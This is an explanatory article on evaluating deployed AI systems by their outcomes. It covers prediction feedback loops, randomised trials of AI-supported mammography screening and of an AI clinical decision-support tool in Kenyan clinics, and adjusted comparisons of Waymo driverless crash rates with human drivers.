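| Share of returns that the AI seems to catch | 67% | 33% |

The AI looks worse as the nurses prevent more readmissions. A hospital that looked only at these figures might switch off a system that was preventing 30 readmissions.

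If a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient's death then seems to confirm the prediction. If doctors did this for ten patients, three of whom would have survived with treatment, all ten predictions would look correct.

Human predictions also change outcomes, which can bias a comparison. Hospitals often test an AI silently, with its warnings hidden, while doctors act on their own judgment. When a doctor correctly flags a high-risk patient, the patient gets treatment and stays well, so the doctor's warning looks false. When only the AI correctly flags a patient, nobody intervenes, so the patient becomes ill and the warning is counted as correct. The silent test therefore tends to favour the AI.

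An analyst can try to estimate what would have happened without the extra care. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) describes methods for this, which need good records of who got the care and why. Where it is ethical, a hospital can also withhold a small random share of warnings and see what happens to those patients. Neither approach measures how much the warnings help, and *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) argues that accuracy figures can't either. Measuring this requires comparing what happens to patients with and without the system, ideally in a randomised trial.

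Retraining can make a model worse when the model also decides which outcomes are seen. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example that amounts to a lender with two types of applicant, all of whom would repay. The lender approves only one type, which makes up 10% of applicants. Each retraining uses only the approved loans, so the model shifts as far as it can towards favouring that type and gets no data showing that the other 90% would have repaid. The paper proposes including the rejected applicants in training, with a cautious assumption about the range of their possible repayment rates. In a lending simulation, this did almost as well as training on everyone's true outcome.

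## Testing patient outcomes in clinical trials

A hospital can avoid many problems with labels by randomly assigning patients to care with or without an AI and then comparing what happens to the two groups. Nobody has to decide whether the AI or the doctor was right about a particular scan. In a breast-screening trial, if the AI leads radiologists to overlook more tumours, more women in the AI group will later come back with a lump. Tests on simulated cases, such as Microsoft's study of MAI-DxO, can't show what happens to patients.

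The trial still needs a record of outcomes, but the comparison can be accurate even if that record has some errors. Suppose 100 women in the ordinary group and 80 in an equally large AI group have a cancer that screening missed, and the cancer registry leaves out a tenth of them in each group. It will show 90 and 72, which is still 20% fewer with the AI. False cases distort the comparison more. If the registry wrongly added 50 cases to each group, it would show 150 and 130, a reduction of only 13%. Such errors can hide harm as well as benefit, which is dangerous in a trial meant to show that an AI is no worse than people.

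### Designing the trial

For an AI that reads images, a computer can randomise each patient. This doesn't work for an AI that advises doctors during consultations, because a doctor who learns something from it in the morning will remember it in the afternoon. Researchers then randomise the doctors, and patients join the group of whichever doctor they see. This takes more patients, because patients of the same doctor tend to have similar results. The number needed rises by a factor of

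1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of patients per doctor and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 90 patients per doctor, a correlation of only 0.0056 means that the trial needs 1.5 times as many patients.

An AI that saves radiologists a lot of work may be worth having even if it catches no more cancers. Researchers can test such an AI in a non-inferiority trial. They first set a *non-inferiority margin*, the largest loss of performance at which the AI still counts as no worse than the human. The AI passes only if the whole confidence interval lies on the acceptable side of the margin. Finding no significant difference isn't enough. If two equal-sized groups each had ten missed cancers, the difference would be zero, but the 95% interval would still include more than twice as many misses with the AI.

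The people who judge the outcomes shouldn't know which group a patient was in, and ideally the patients shouldn't either. Doctors who use the AI can't be blinded, so it helps to choose an outcome they can't easily influence. A radiologist who trusts the AI may send more women for biopsies, and more biopsies find more cancers. The radiologist has much less influence over whether a woman finds a lump a year later.

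### The MASAI trial

According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the strongest evidence that AI helps doctors find disease in images comes from breast screening and colonoscopy, where researchers have run randomised trials. The MASAI trial took place at four screening sites in south-west Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard screening after staff had taken their mammograms. Neither the women nor those staff knew the group assignments.

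Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, and the second could see the first's opinion. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 to 10, they could also switch on marks over suspicious areas after a first look without them.

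The radiologists knew which group they were reading for, but the same 16 people read for both. Before each session they rolled a die to decide which group to read, so differences in skill are unlikely to explain the results.

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are those diagnosed between screening rounds. Lång and colleagues set a margin of up to 20% more interval cancers in the AI group, which at the control group's rate is one extra per 2,800 women. They took the saving in radiologists' work into account when setting this margin.

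The table combines the final results from Gommers and colleagues with earlier results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025).

| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Share of known cancers detected at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
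| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, with a 95% interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The AI therefore passed the non-inferiority test, but the trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports an absolute reduction of 0.21 per 1,000 women, with an interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

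The AI only just passed. With two more interval cancers in the AI group, the upper limit of the confidence interval would have been about 21% more. If each group had had 93 interval cancers, the confidence interval would have run from about 25% fewer to 33% more, and the AI would have failed. Because there were so few interval cancers, the AI group had to do better than the control group for the trial to show that the AI was not much worse.

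Interval cancers are also an imperfect measure of radiologists' mistakes, because some grow after the scan or don't show up on it. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (2025), Subelack, Morant and colleagues had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers, and the radiologists saw signs of cancer in only 31%. If the same share applied in Sweden, radiologists could have spotted about 29 of the control group's 93 interval cancers.

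The reduction in work is much clearer. Radiologists made 44% fewer readings in the AI group, with only seven more false alarms. That saves about 970 hours at 50 readings an hour, the speed Lång and colleagues assumed.

### Replacing one radiologist but not both

About 92% of the women in the AI group had their scans read by one radiologist instead of two. The trial supports replacing the second radiologist for women with scores below 10, provided the first radiologist sees the AI's scores and marks. It doesn't show how much the scores and the marks each contributed, or how well one radiologist would do without them.

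In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every mammogram and radiologists made every final decision, so the trial did not test removing both radiologists. The radiologists often overruled the AI. They had instructions to recall women the AI placed in roughly the top 1% of risk for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 39% of these women.

Lång and colleagues' figures for the AI group among the first 80,000 women suggest that if the AI had recalled everyone with a score of 10 and nobody else, it would have recalled 2,875 women, including 208 whose cancers the radiologists detected. Most of the other 2,667 would have been false alarms, compared with the 617 that actually occurred. The AI would also have cleared 36 women with lower scores whose cancers the radiologists detected. A higher cut-off would have reduced the false alarms but missed more cancers.

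Letting the AI clear only the lowest-risk women looks more promising. Among the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7, radiologists detected six cancers, or about one per 5,000 women. But radiologists recalled some women because the women had reported symptoms, such as a lump. These made up 114 of the 440 recalls among women with scores below 10, and a program given only the images could not take the symptoms into account.

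The result also comes from one version of the software, used by mostly experienced radiologists at a single reading centre. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with a newer one on past mammograms. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, the share stayed at about 45%. An update can therefore improve the software's recognition of cancers that radiologists already find without improving its recognition of those they miss.

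### Whether the extra cancers needed treatment

AI-supported screening detected 76 more cancers than standard screening, about one for every 700 women. Tissue samples confirmed that they were cancers, but some breast cancers grow so slowly that the woman would die of something else before the cancer harmed her. Detecting one of these, called overdiagnosis, can lead to unnecessary surgery and other treatment. Doctors can't tell which women were overdiagnosed, because they treat nearly every cancer they find.

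Overdiagnosis also raises sensitivity. If the AI had led radiologists to 76 harmless cancers and prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen from 73.8% to 78.4%. The number of interval cancers is better evidence, because it should fall when radiologists detect dangerous cancers earlier but not when they detect harmless ones. The AI group had 76 more cancers detected at screening and 11 fewer interval cancers, so after follow-up it still had 65 more known cancers than the control group (420 against 355). Apart from chance differences between the groups, those 65 cancers would otherwise have appeared after follow-up or never.

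The types of the 76 extra cancers are mixed evidence on whether they would have caused harm. Of these, 53 were invasive, meaning that they had grown into the surrounding tissue. The other 23 were *in situ*, still confined to where they began, and some cancers of this kind never spread. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest grade of in situ cancer in the milk ducts, the kind most likely to be harmless, but they found 12 more of the highest grade. The AI group also had 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with 6 in the control group. However, 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, which usually grows slowly.

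The interim results were more worrying than the final ones. Among the first 80,000 women, 22 of the 41 extra cancers were in situ, which Lång and colleagues said could be a concern. By the end of the trial, 23 of the 76 extra cancers were in situ.

The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* argues that the extra cancers suggest a real benefit rather than overdiagnosis, since most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. But one would expect small tumours that haven't spread with either earlier detection or overdiagnosis.

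A fall in advanced cancers would be stronger evidence of benefit. The AI group had about 15% fewer tumours larger than 20 mm than the control group (82 versus 96, including both screening and interval cancers), but chance could explain the difference. Another Swedish trial, *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, uses advanced cancer as its main outcome. Over 27 months, it counts interval cancers, invasive tumours over 15 mm and cancers that have reached the lymph nodes. Harmless cancers are less likely to meet these criteria.

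The next screening round could also help show whether the extra cancers were dangerous. If the AI found dangerous cancers early, radiologists should find the corresponding cancers in the control group later, and the surplus of 65 should shrink. If the extra cancers were harmless and would never have shown up, the surplus should remain. But this test works only if the control group keeps getting standard screening. With AI support, radiologists might find the same harmless cancers in that group, and the surplus would disappear even though nobody had benefited. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have already started introducing AI-supported screening.

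| Outcome | Time after screening | What it can show about the extra cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Type and stage at detection | Weeks or months | Whether they look aggressive or slow-growing |
| Interval cancers | About two years | Whether earlier detection prevents cancers from appearing between rounds |
| Cancers at the next round | One and a half to two years in Sweden | Whether the control group catches up |
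| Deaths from breast cancer | Often ten years or more | Whether earlier detection saves lives |

Deaths are the most important outcome but the hardest to use. Suppose 3 in 1,000 women in the control group died of breast cancer within ten years. A trial the size of MASAI would have about 160 deaths in that group, and the AI would have to prevent about a fifth of them before the difference could be distinguished from chance. After ten years, hospitals would probably be using different software.

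Overdiagnosis may be uncommon in ordinary screening. Allegretto's *Breast cancer overdiagnosis rates are low in mammography screening* reports a British estimate that 3.7% of cancers detected at screening are overdiagnosed. The share could be higher among the extra cancers that radiologists detect only with an AI's help, but MASAI's results don't yet show whether it is.

### Why PRAIM is weaker evidence

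PRAIM, a German study, was more than four times the size of MASAI, but it was not randomised. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and each could choose whether to use the AI for it. The AI group consisted of the mammograms for which at least one radiologist used the AI. PRAIM therefore tested adding an AI to two radiologists rather than replacing one of them.

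The choice made the groups different, with the AI tagging 59.4% of mammograms as normal in the AI group and 53.3% in the control group. The researchers adjusted for this tag and for the radiologists who read each mammogram, giving most weight to the kinds of mammogram that were common in both groups.

| Per 1,000 women | With AI, raw | Without AI, raw | With AI, adjusted | Without AI, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
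| Cancers detected | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment more than doubled the AI's advantage in detecting cancers, from about 8% to 17.6%, and turned a higher recall rate into a slightly lower one. Radiologists who recall many women may have used the AI more often, in which case the adjusted figures are closer to the truth. Reassuringly, the researchers found almost no effect when they ran the same analysis on a sham intervention. But they could not adjust for unrecorded reasons for using the AI, such as how tired a radiologist felt. The raw numbers from MASAI can be compared without this kind of adjustment.

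PRAIM also raises more concern about overdiagnosis. After adjustment, in situ cancers were 68% more common in the AI group, while invasive cancers were only 8% more common, a difference that chance could explain. The report covered detection and recalls but not interval cancers, so it can't show whether screening missed fewer cancers with AI.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the mammograms that the AI tagged as normal, nearly 57% of the total. Detection in the AI group would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls would have been 15% lower. In the actual AI group, radiologists found only 20 of the 1,679 cancers in mammograms tagged as normal. These results support a trial of letting the AI clear some women alone, but they can't replace one, because radiologists might read the remaining mammograms differently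 if they knew that nobody would read the rest.

### AI advice in Kenyan clinics

An AI can also improve doctors' ratings without a measurable effect on patients. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It reads the notes of clinical officers, who provide most primary care in Kenya, and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal means there may be a serious problem, which the clinical officer has to look at before continuing.

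In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 visits at Penda, which had given an AI tool to about half of its clinical officers, in effect at random. Independent physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing who had used the tool, and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with it. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

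The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error. On a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.23 for diagnosis and 0.22 for treatment. Random disagreement usually makes a difference in error rates harder to detect, so it is unlikely to have produced one. A bigger worry is that the physicians judged care from the notes. Clinical officers with the AI wrote longer notes, about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end of the study, and a fuller note can make the same care look better.

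In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. Chance could explain the difference, and about 60% of patients gave no answer.

A later randomised trial in the same network used patient outcomes as its main measure. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants who did not know the group assignments phoned the patients on days 3 and 14. Two physicians, who also did not know the assignments, judged each reported event, and a third decided if they could not agree.

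Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjusting for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show a benefit. The adjustment changed the direction of the result because randomising only 103 people had split the clinics' patients unevenly between the groups. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while another supplied 90 and 585. MASAI avoided this problem by randomising individual women.

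The trial can't rule out a modest benefit. The researchers designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, and the results are consistent with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more.

The physicians again rated the notes from the AI group higher, with better diagnoses and treatment plans. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) put this finding in its headline. But the groups did not differ measurably in the correct use of antibiotics, the treatment of malaria or the diagnosis of high blood pressure. Although some of these comparisons involved few patients, they support the suspicion that the notes improved more than the care.

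Clinical officers also ignored much of the advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinical officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and partly in another 57%. Penda had coached staff to respond to the alerts in the earlier study, while the trial added no incentives to use the tool. The result therefore reflects how clinicians used the tool, and more consistent use might have led to better patient outcomes.

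Patient outcomes can also make poor care look good. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines later sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. The first group may have been pleased to get a prescription. A trial that counted only visits to other providers as failures could have favoured clinicians who prescribed unnecessary antibiotics.

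Fourteen days is also too short for some benefits to appear. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who credits the tool with prompting her to find signs of a heart defect in a baby she would otherwise have sent home. If she had, the baby might have seemed well for the next two weeks, and the trial might not have counted the missed diagnosis as a failure. Hospital admissions and deaths would be more meaningful outcomes, but they are rare in primary care. Agweyu and colleagues report an estimate that detecting a modest difference in either would take more than 100,000 patients.

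## Matching crash counts for driverless cars and human drivers

Nobody assigns car journeys at random to driverless cars and human drivers, so analysts have to use existing crash records and adjust for differences that randomisation would have balanced. Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, because other operators publish little or nothing about how far their cars drive.

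### Two records kept under different rules

Since 2021, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. Until June 2025, they had to report nearly any physical contact. One report described a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot. Human drivers generally have to report a crash to the police only if it causes injury or damage above a threshold, which is $1,000 in California and Texas and $300 in Arizona. Many don't report even those crashes, sometimes to avoid higher insurance premiums. Around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers.

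Dividing each official count by the miles driven would therefore make driverless cars look much worse than they are. One remedy is an *underreporting adjustment*, which scales up the human count. If 32% of injury crashes go unreported, police records contain 68 of every 100, so the analyst divides the human count by 0.68, which raises it by 47%.

The adjustment is larger and less certain for crashes that only damage property. Waymo's safety page cites the same NHTSA research for an unreported share of 60% in one part and 69.7% in another. The human count is multiplied by 2.5 if the share is 60% and by 3.3 if it is 69.7%. An analyst can avoid the adjustment by removing minor incidents from the driverless record or by comparing only crashes that both records should capture well, such as those in which an airbag deployed.

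Several other things have to match:

| What has to match | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Severity | A scratched bumper in the fleet's record counts the same as a wrecked car in the police record |
| Road type | A fleet that stays off freeways faces more junctions and pedestrians per mile than the average driver |
| Place and time | A taxi fleet does more of its driving in dense areas and late at night, when people crash more often |
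| Vehicle | A fleet of new cars gets credit for better brakes and safety features as well as better driving |
| Mileage | Without miles there is no crash rate, and miles with a human supervisor don't measure driverless operation |
| Occupancy | An empty car has nobody inside to injure |

The human and driverless rates also need to count the same thing. In 2022, US police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A driverless fleet's rate counts each of its cars that crashes, so the comparable human figure is 3.3. A fleet that drove exactly as well as the average person would seem to crash nearly twice as often as people if its rate were compared with 1.9.

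In 2025, researchers from Waymo, IIHS and elsewhere published the RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist, which lists such problems and their remedies. It recommends reporting crashes per mile rather than miles per crash. An extra 250,000 miles per crash halves the crash rate if the starting point is 250,000, but cuts it by only a quarter if the starting point is 750,000.

### The IIHS study

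Teoh and colleagues at IIHS started with 1,692 reports to NHTSA covering July 2021 to December 2024. Companies had often filed several reports on the same crash, and removing duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers then cut these to 736 by dropping incidents that were not crashes, happened off public roads or occurred while a human was driving, along with two that had no usable description.

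Three authors judged from each description whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police, ignoring the expensive sensors and the company name on the car. If two of the three agreed, they accepted that answer, and they discussed the remaining cases. A crash with a deployed airbag always counted as reportable, but one in which somebody complained of pain and then left the scene usually did not. The answers were "yes" for 80 incidents, "maybe" for 79 and "no" for 577. The researchers counted every "maybe" as reportable, which biases the comparison against the driverless cars.

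Waymo cars with no human driver had 64 reportable crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas and years had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, excluding freeways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%). Without the 39 "maybe" cases among the 64, the rate would have been 88% lower.

| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
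|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

Two crashes in Austin are too few to draw a conclusion from. Los Angeles accounts for 41% of the human miles but only 10% of Waymo's. Weighting each area's human rate by Waymo's miles there corrects for this imbalance and gives a reduction of 67%, little different from the unadjusted figure.

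The 35% advantage in San Francisco is much less certain. Allowing for chance in Waymo's 25 crashes, it could be from about 4% to 58%. The 35% figure is probably an underestimate, because police records there seem to omit many minor crashes. Over half of the area's police-reported crashes involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix. Waymo (2025) also notes systematic underreporting of damage-only crashes in California. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate in San Francisco was 76% lower, though this is based on only five Waymo crashes.

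Across all four areas, Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than that of human drivers, based on 14 crashes. Injury severity was unknown in another seven crashes, and if all seven had injured someone, the reduction would be about 72%. Waymo cars drove into the back of another vehicle twice, a rate 91% lower than for human drivers. Other vehicles hit Waymo cars from behind at a 40% lower rate, but chance could explain that difference.

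The study matched driving conditions only roughly. It did not adjust for time of day or type of vehicle, and it compared Waymo's service area in San Francisco with a region that includes Oakland. The official estimate of human mileage also fell by 18% in Phoenix and rose by 29% around San Francisco in 2024, which the researchers thought might reflect an error or a change in state reporting.

### How wrong the coding would have to be

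Because the reasonable-person test is subjective, a *tipping-point analysis* is useful for finding how many wrong classifications would eliminate the gap between Waymo and human drivers. At the human rate, Waymo's driverless cars would have had about 203 reportable crashes instead of 64, a difference of about 139. The researchers had coded 308 other driverless Waymo crashes as not reportable. To eliminate the gap, they would have to be wrong about 45% of those 308 crashes, without having wrongly counted any of the 64 as reportable.

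The reports to NHTSA give some idea of how often the codes were wrong. Police involvement was noted in 16% of all the incidents coded "no", 42% of those coded "maybe" and 68% of those coded "yes". If 16% of Waymo's 308 "no" codes were mistakes, its crash total would rise by 49, from 64 to 113, and its crash rate would still be 44% lower than the human rate.

Teoh and colleagues argue that their count was conservative, since the police were not involved in every crash they considered reportable. But the "no" group is so large that the percentages work out to police involvement in about 180 of the 736 incidents, more than the 159 counted as reportable. If crashes were counted by police involvement instead of the researchers' judgment, and the percentages for all operators applied to Waymo, Waymo would have about 83 crashes and a rate 59% lower than the human one. Even 83 may be too many, because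 an officer can attend a crash without filing a report.

In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to apply a similar test. The model classified 26.8% of incidents as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% in the IIHS study. Raising Waymo's 64 crashes in the same proportion would give about 79, or 61% fewer crashes than human drivers.

Jang also found gaps in the descriptions, which the companies write themselves. The reports named a police agency in 512 incidents, and the model coded 240 of these as not reportable. In 237 of the 240, the description did not mention the police. Closer reading would not fix this, so an evaluator should also check the report's separate entries for injuries, airbags and police.

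The mileage also comes from Waymo. The two rates would be equal if its cars had driven about 16 million miles instead of 50 million. An error that large seems unlikely, but the margin is much smaller in San Francisco, where 13 or 14 more reportable crashes would have erased the advantage.

### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's page covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the human benchmark of 3.77. Crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle were also 82% less frequent, at 0.29 per million miles compared with 1.61. Fatal crashes are still too rare to compare separately.

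Waymo calculates the human rate from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It divides the injury count by 0.68 to allow for unreported crashes. Then it gives more weight to the places where its own cars drive most, using map cells of about half a square mile.

To illustrate this weighting with invented numbers, suppose human drivers have 8 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs. If they drive a fifth of their miles downtown, their average is 3.2. A taxi fleet that drives three-fifths of its miles downtown should be compared with a human average weighted the same way, which is 5.6. In Waymo's data through July 2024, the weighting raised the human injury rate from 2.97 to 3.84 per million miles.

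Together, these two adjustments raise the estimated reduction from about 66% to 82%, assuming that the weighting has the same effect now as in 2024. Without only the allowance for unreported crashes, the reduction would be about 74%. The weighting should stay because it corrects a real mismatch. The allowance is less reliable because it applies a national average to cities whose drivers may report a larger or smaller share of their crashes.

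The airbag comparison is better evidence because it doesn't adjust the human rate for unreported crashes. People probably fail to report some airbag crashes, so the human rate may be too low. An airbag also deploys whether or not anyone is in the car.

*Do time of day and day of week matter*, a study by Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, matched crash rates by hour as well as place. People who drove where and when Waymo's cars do would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the overall population. Over 127 million miles, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes than this benchmark. Crash rates rise after midnight partly because more drivers are drunk. Matching the hour fairly accounts for the danger that drunk drivers pose to a driverless car, but it also counts the crashes they cause in the human rate. This method is therefore better for comparing driverless cars with average drivers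 than with sober ones.

Waymo publishes its list of crashes and its miles in each map cell, so outsiders can check the calculation. It credits two outsiders, Tim Lee and Edouard Hesse, with prompting some of the changes it made in October 2024. Those changes included counting injuries of unknown severity, which raised Waymo's crash rate, and the weighting by place, which raised the human rate.

### Two human injury rates for San Francisco

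Waymo puts the rate for human drivers in San Francisco at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues puts it at 1.27. San Francisco has the lowest human-driver rate of the four areas in the IIHS study but the highest of the five on Waymo's page. The table shows the IIHS figures after applying the same allowance for unreported crashes.

| Area | IIHS human rate | IIHS rate divided by 0.68 | Waymo's human rate |
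|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

The allowance closes the gap in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's figure is still 3.6 times the IIHS figure. The most likely reason is that the IIHS figure covers the whole urban region, including Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo's is weighted most heavily toward the streets where its taxis are busiest. The years and the estimates of human mileage also differ, and the IIHS researchers often had to match California crashes to the region by city name because coordinates were missing.

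At Waymo's benchmark rates, people would have had about 1,020 injury crashes over the miles its cars drove, about 550 of them in San Francisco. Using a human rate of 1.87 there instead of 6.71 would also lower the overall reduction from 82% to about 71%.

In San Francisco, Waymo's figures give a 90% reduction. Comparing its crash rate of 0.67 with the unadjusted IIHS figure of 1.27 gives a reduction of only 47%. That comparison is unfair to Waymo because it sets taxis in a dense city against drivers across a whole region and ignores the injury crashes that people don't report. Since the driverless cars still have the lower rate, a city official could reasonably conclude that they have fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, but shouldn't rely on the 90% without checking how Waymo calculated the human rate.

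### Insurance claims

Insurance claims offer a check that doesn't depend on police reports. The reinsurance company Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers. Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury.

CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) suggests that Waymo's figures might look less impressive beside new cars with modern driver assistance. The study also compared Waymo with the latest generation of human-driven vehicles, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the reductions were still 86% and 90%. The use of older cars in the main comparison can therefore explain only a little of Waymo's advantage in claims.

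Liability claims reflect blame more than crash involvement. A driver who hits a stationary Waymo car from behind would not normally have a claim against Waymo. Since Waymo's cars are seldom the striking vehicle in a crash, claims should make them look better than a count of all crashes would. The 92% therefore can't be read as a more accurate version of the 82%. The study also depends on Waymo's mileage, like the others, and Waymo took part in it.

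### Crash types, tow trucks and empty cars

Jang compares the share of crashes that are of a given type for driverless cars and for human drivers. This doesn't require mileage, so he can include operators that don't publish their miles. He compares 828 driverless-car incidents from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes for human drivers.

The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on the definitions. For crashes with no other road user, the ratio was 0.19 to 0.56. In the more serious rear-end crashes, other vehicles hit driverless cars about eight times as often as driverless cars hit other vehicles.

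These shares can't show whether driverless cars crash less often than human drivers. A fleet that had as many single-vehicle crashes per mile as human drivers, but twice as many of every other kind, would have a smaller share of single-vehicle crashes even though it crashed more often. The shares are, however, consistent with the IIHS finding that Waymo cars rarely rear-end anyone.

Jang also shows why a tow is a poor sign of a serious crash. Only the automated car was towed in 791 incidents, while the other vehicle was towed in 159. Companies have a car towed if it can't resume driving itself, even when the damage is slight. When Jang counted any tow as a sign of severity, reversing crashes seemed to make up ten times as large a share of severe crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers, but none remained when he counted only tows of the other vehicle.

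Empty cars affect injury figures more. About half of the driverless cars in Jang's data had nobody inside. Among the more serious crashes, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. Counting only occupied driverless cars raised the 28% to 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. If Waymo's injury crashes rose in the same proportion, its overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 72% instead of 82%. This is a rough estimate, because trips with passengers may differ in route and time from trips without them.

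Whether to correct for empty cars depends on whose safety is at issue. Pedestrians and other drivers benefit if a car causes fewer injuries per mile, whether or not it is empty. A passenger choosing between a driverless taxi and a human driver needs the figure for occupied cars. Waymo replies that empty cars can't explain the whole difference, since its injury count includes people outside its cars and its airbag results show a similar difference.

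### Other objections

Waymo compares its cars with all drivers, not only sober and attentive ones, and argues that this measures the cars' effect on current road safety. Another option is to compare them with professional drivers who carry passengers on the same streets. Chen and Shladover, in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), compared driverless cars with Uber drivers in San Francisco. Waymo objects that there is no public data outsiders could use to verify such a comparison across a wide range of crash types.

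Waymo's cars can also ask remote staff for help in unusual situations, so the crash rates describe the cars and the staff together. The company says an independent audit found its remote assistance in line with industry best practice, but a city that relies on the crash rates should still ask whether the number of staff per car has changed.

The counts also omit crashes that a car causes without making contact. If a Waymo car stops suddenly and two cars behind it collide, Waymo leaves the crash out unless its own car is hit. This matches police data, which omit vehicles that made no contact. The same rule applies to human drivers, but it would favour driverless cars if they cause more of these crashes than people do.

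Cheap driverless taxis could also add traffic. Waymo argues that overall driving would have to increase by more than 80% to cancel the benefit. Based on its injury figures, the benefit would disappear at about 5.6 driverless miles for each human-driven mile replaced. But if a passenger would otherwise have taken the bus, the taxi trip replaces no car journey, so it adds to the number of crashes however well the car drives.

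### Why Tesla's comparisons are harder to interpret

Tesla publishes crash rates for cars using its driver-assistance software. The software is usually Level 2 automation, which steers and controls speed while a human watches the road and stays ready to take over. A crash rate for these cars measures the driver and the software together, so it can't show how either would do alone. Drivers who use the software may also be more careful than those who don't, or may pay less attention once it is running.

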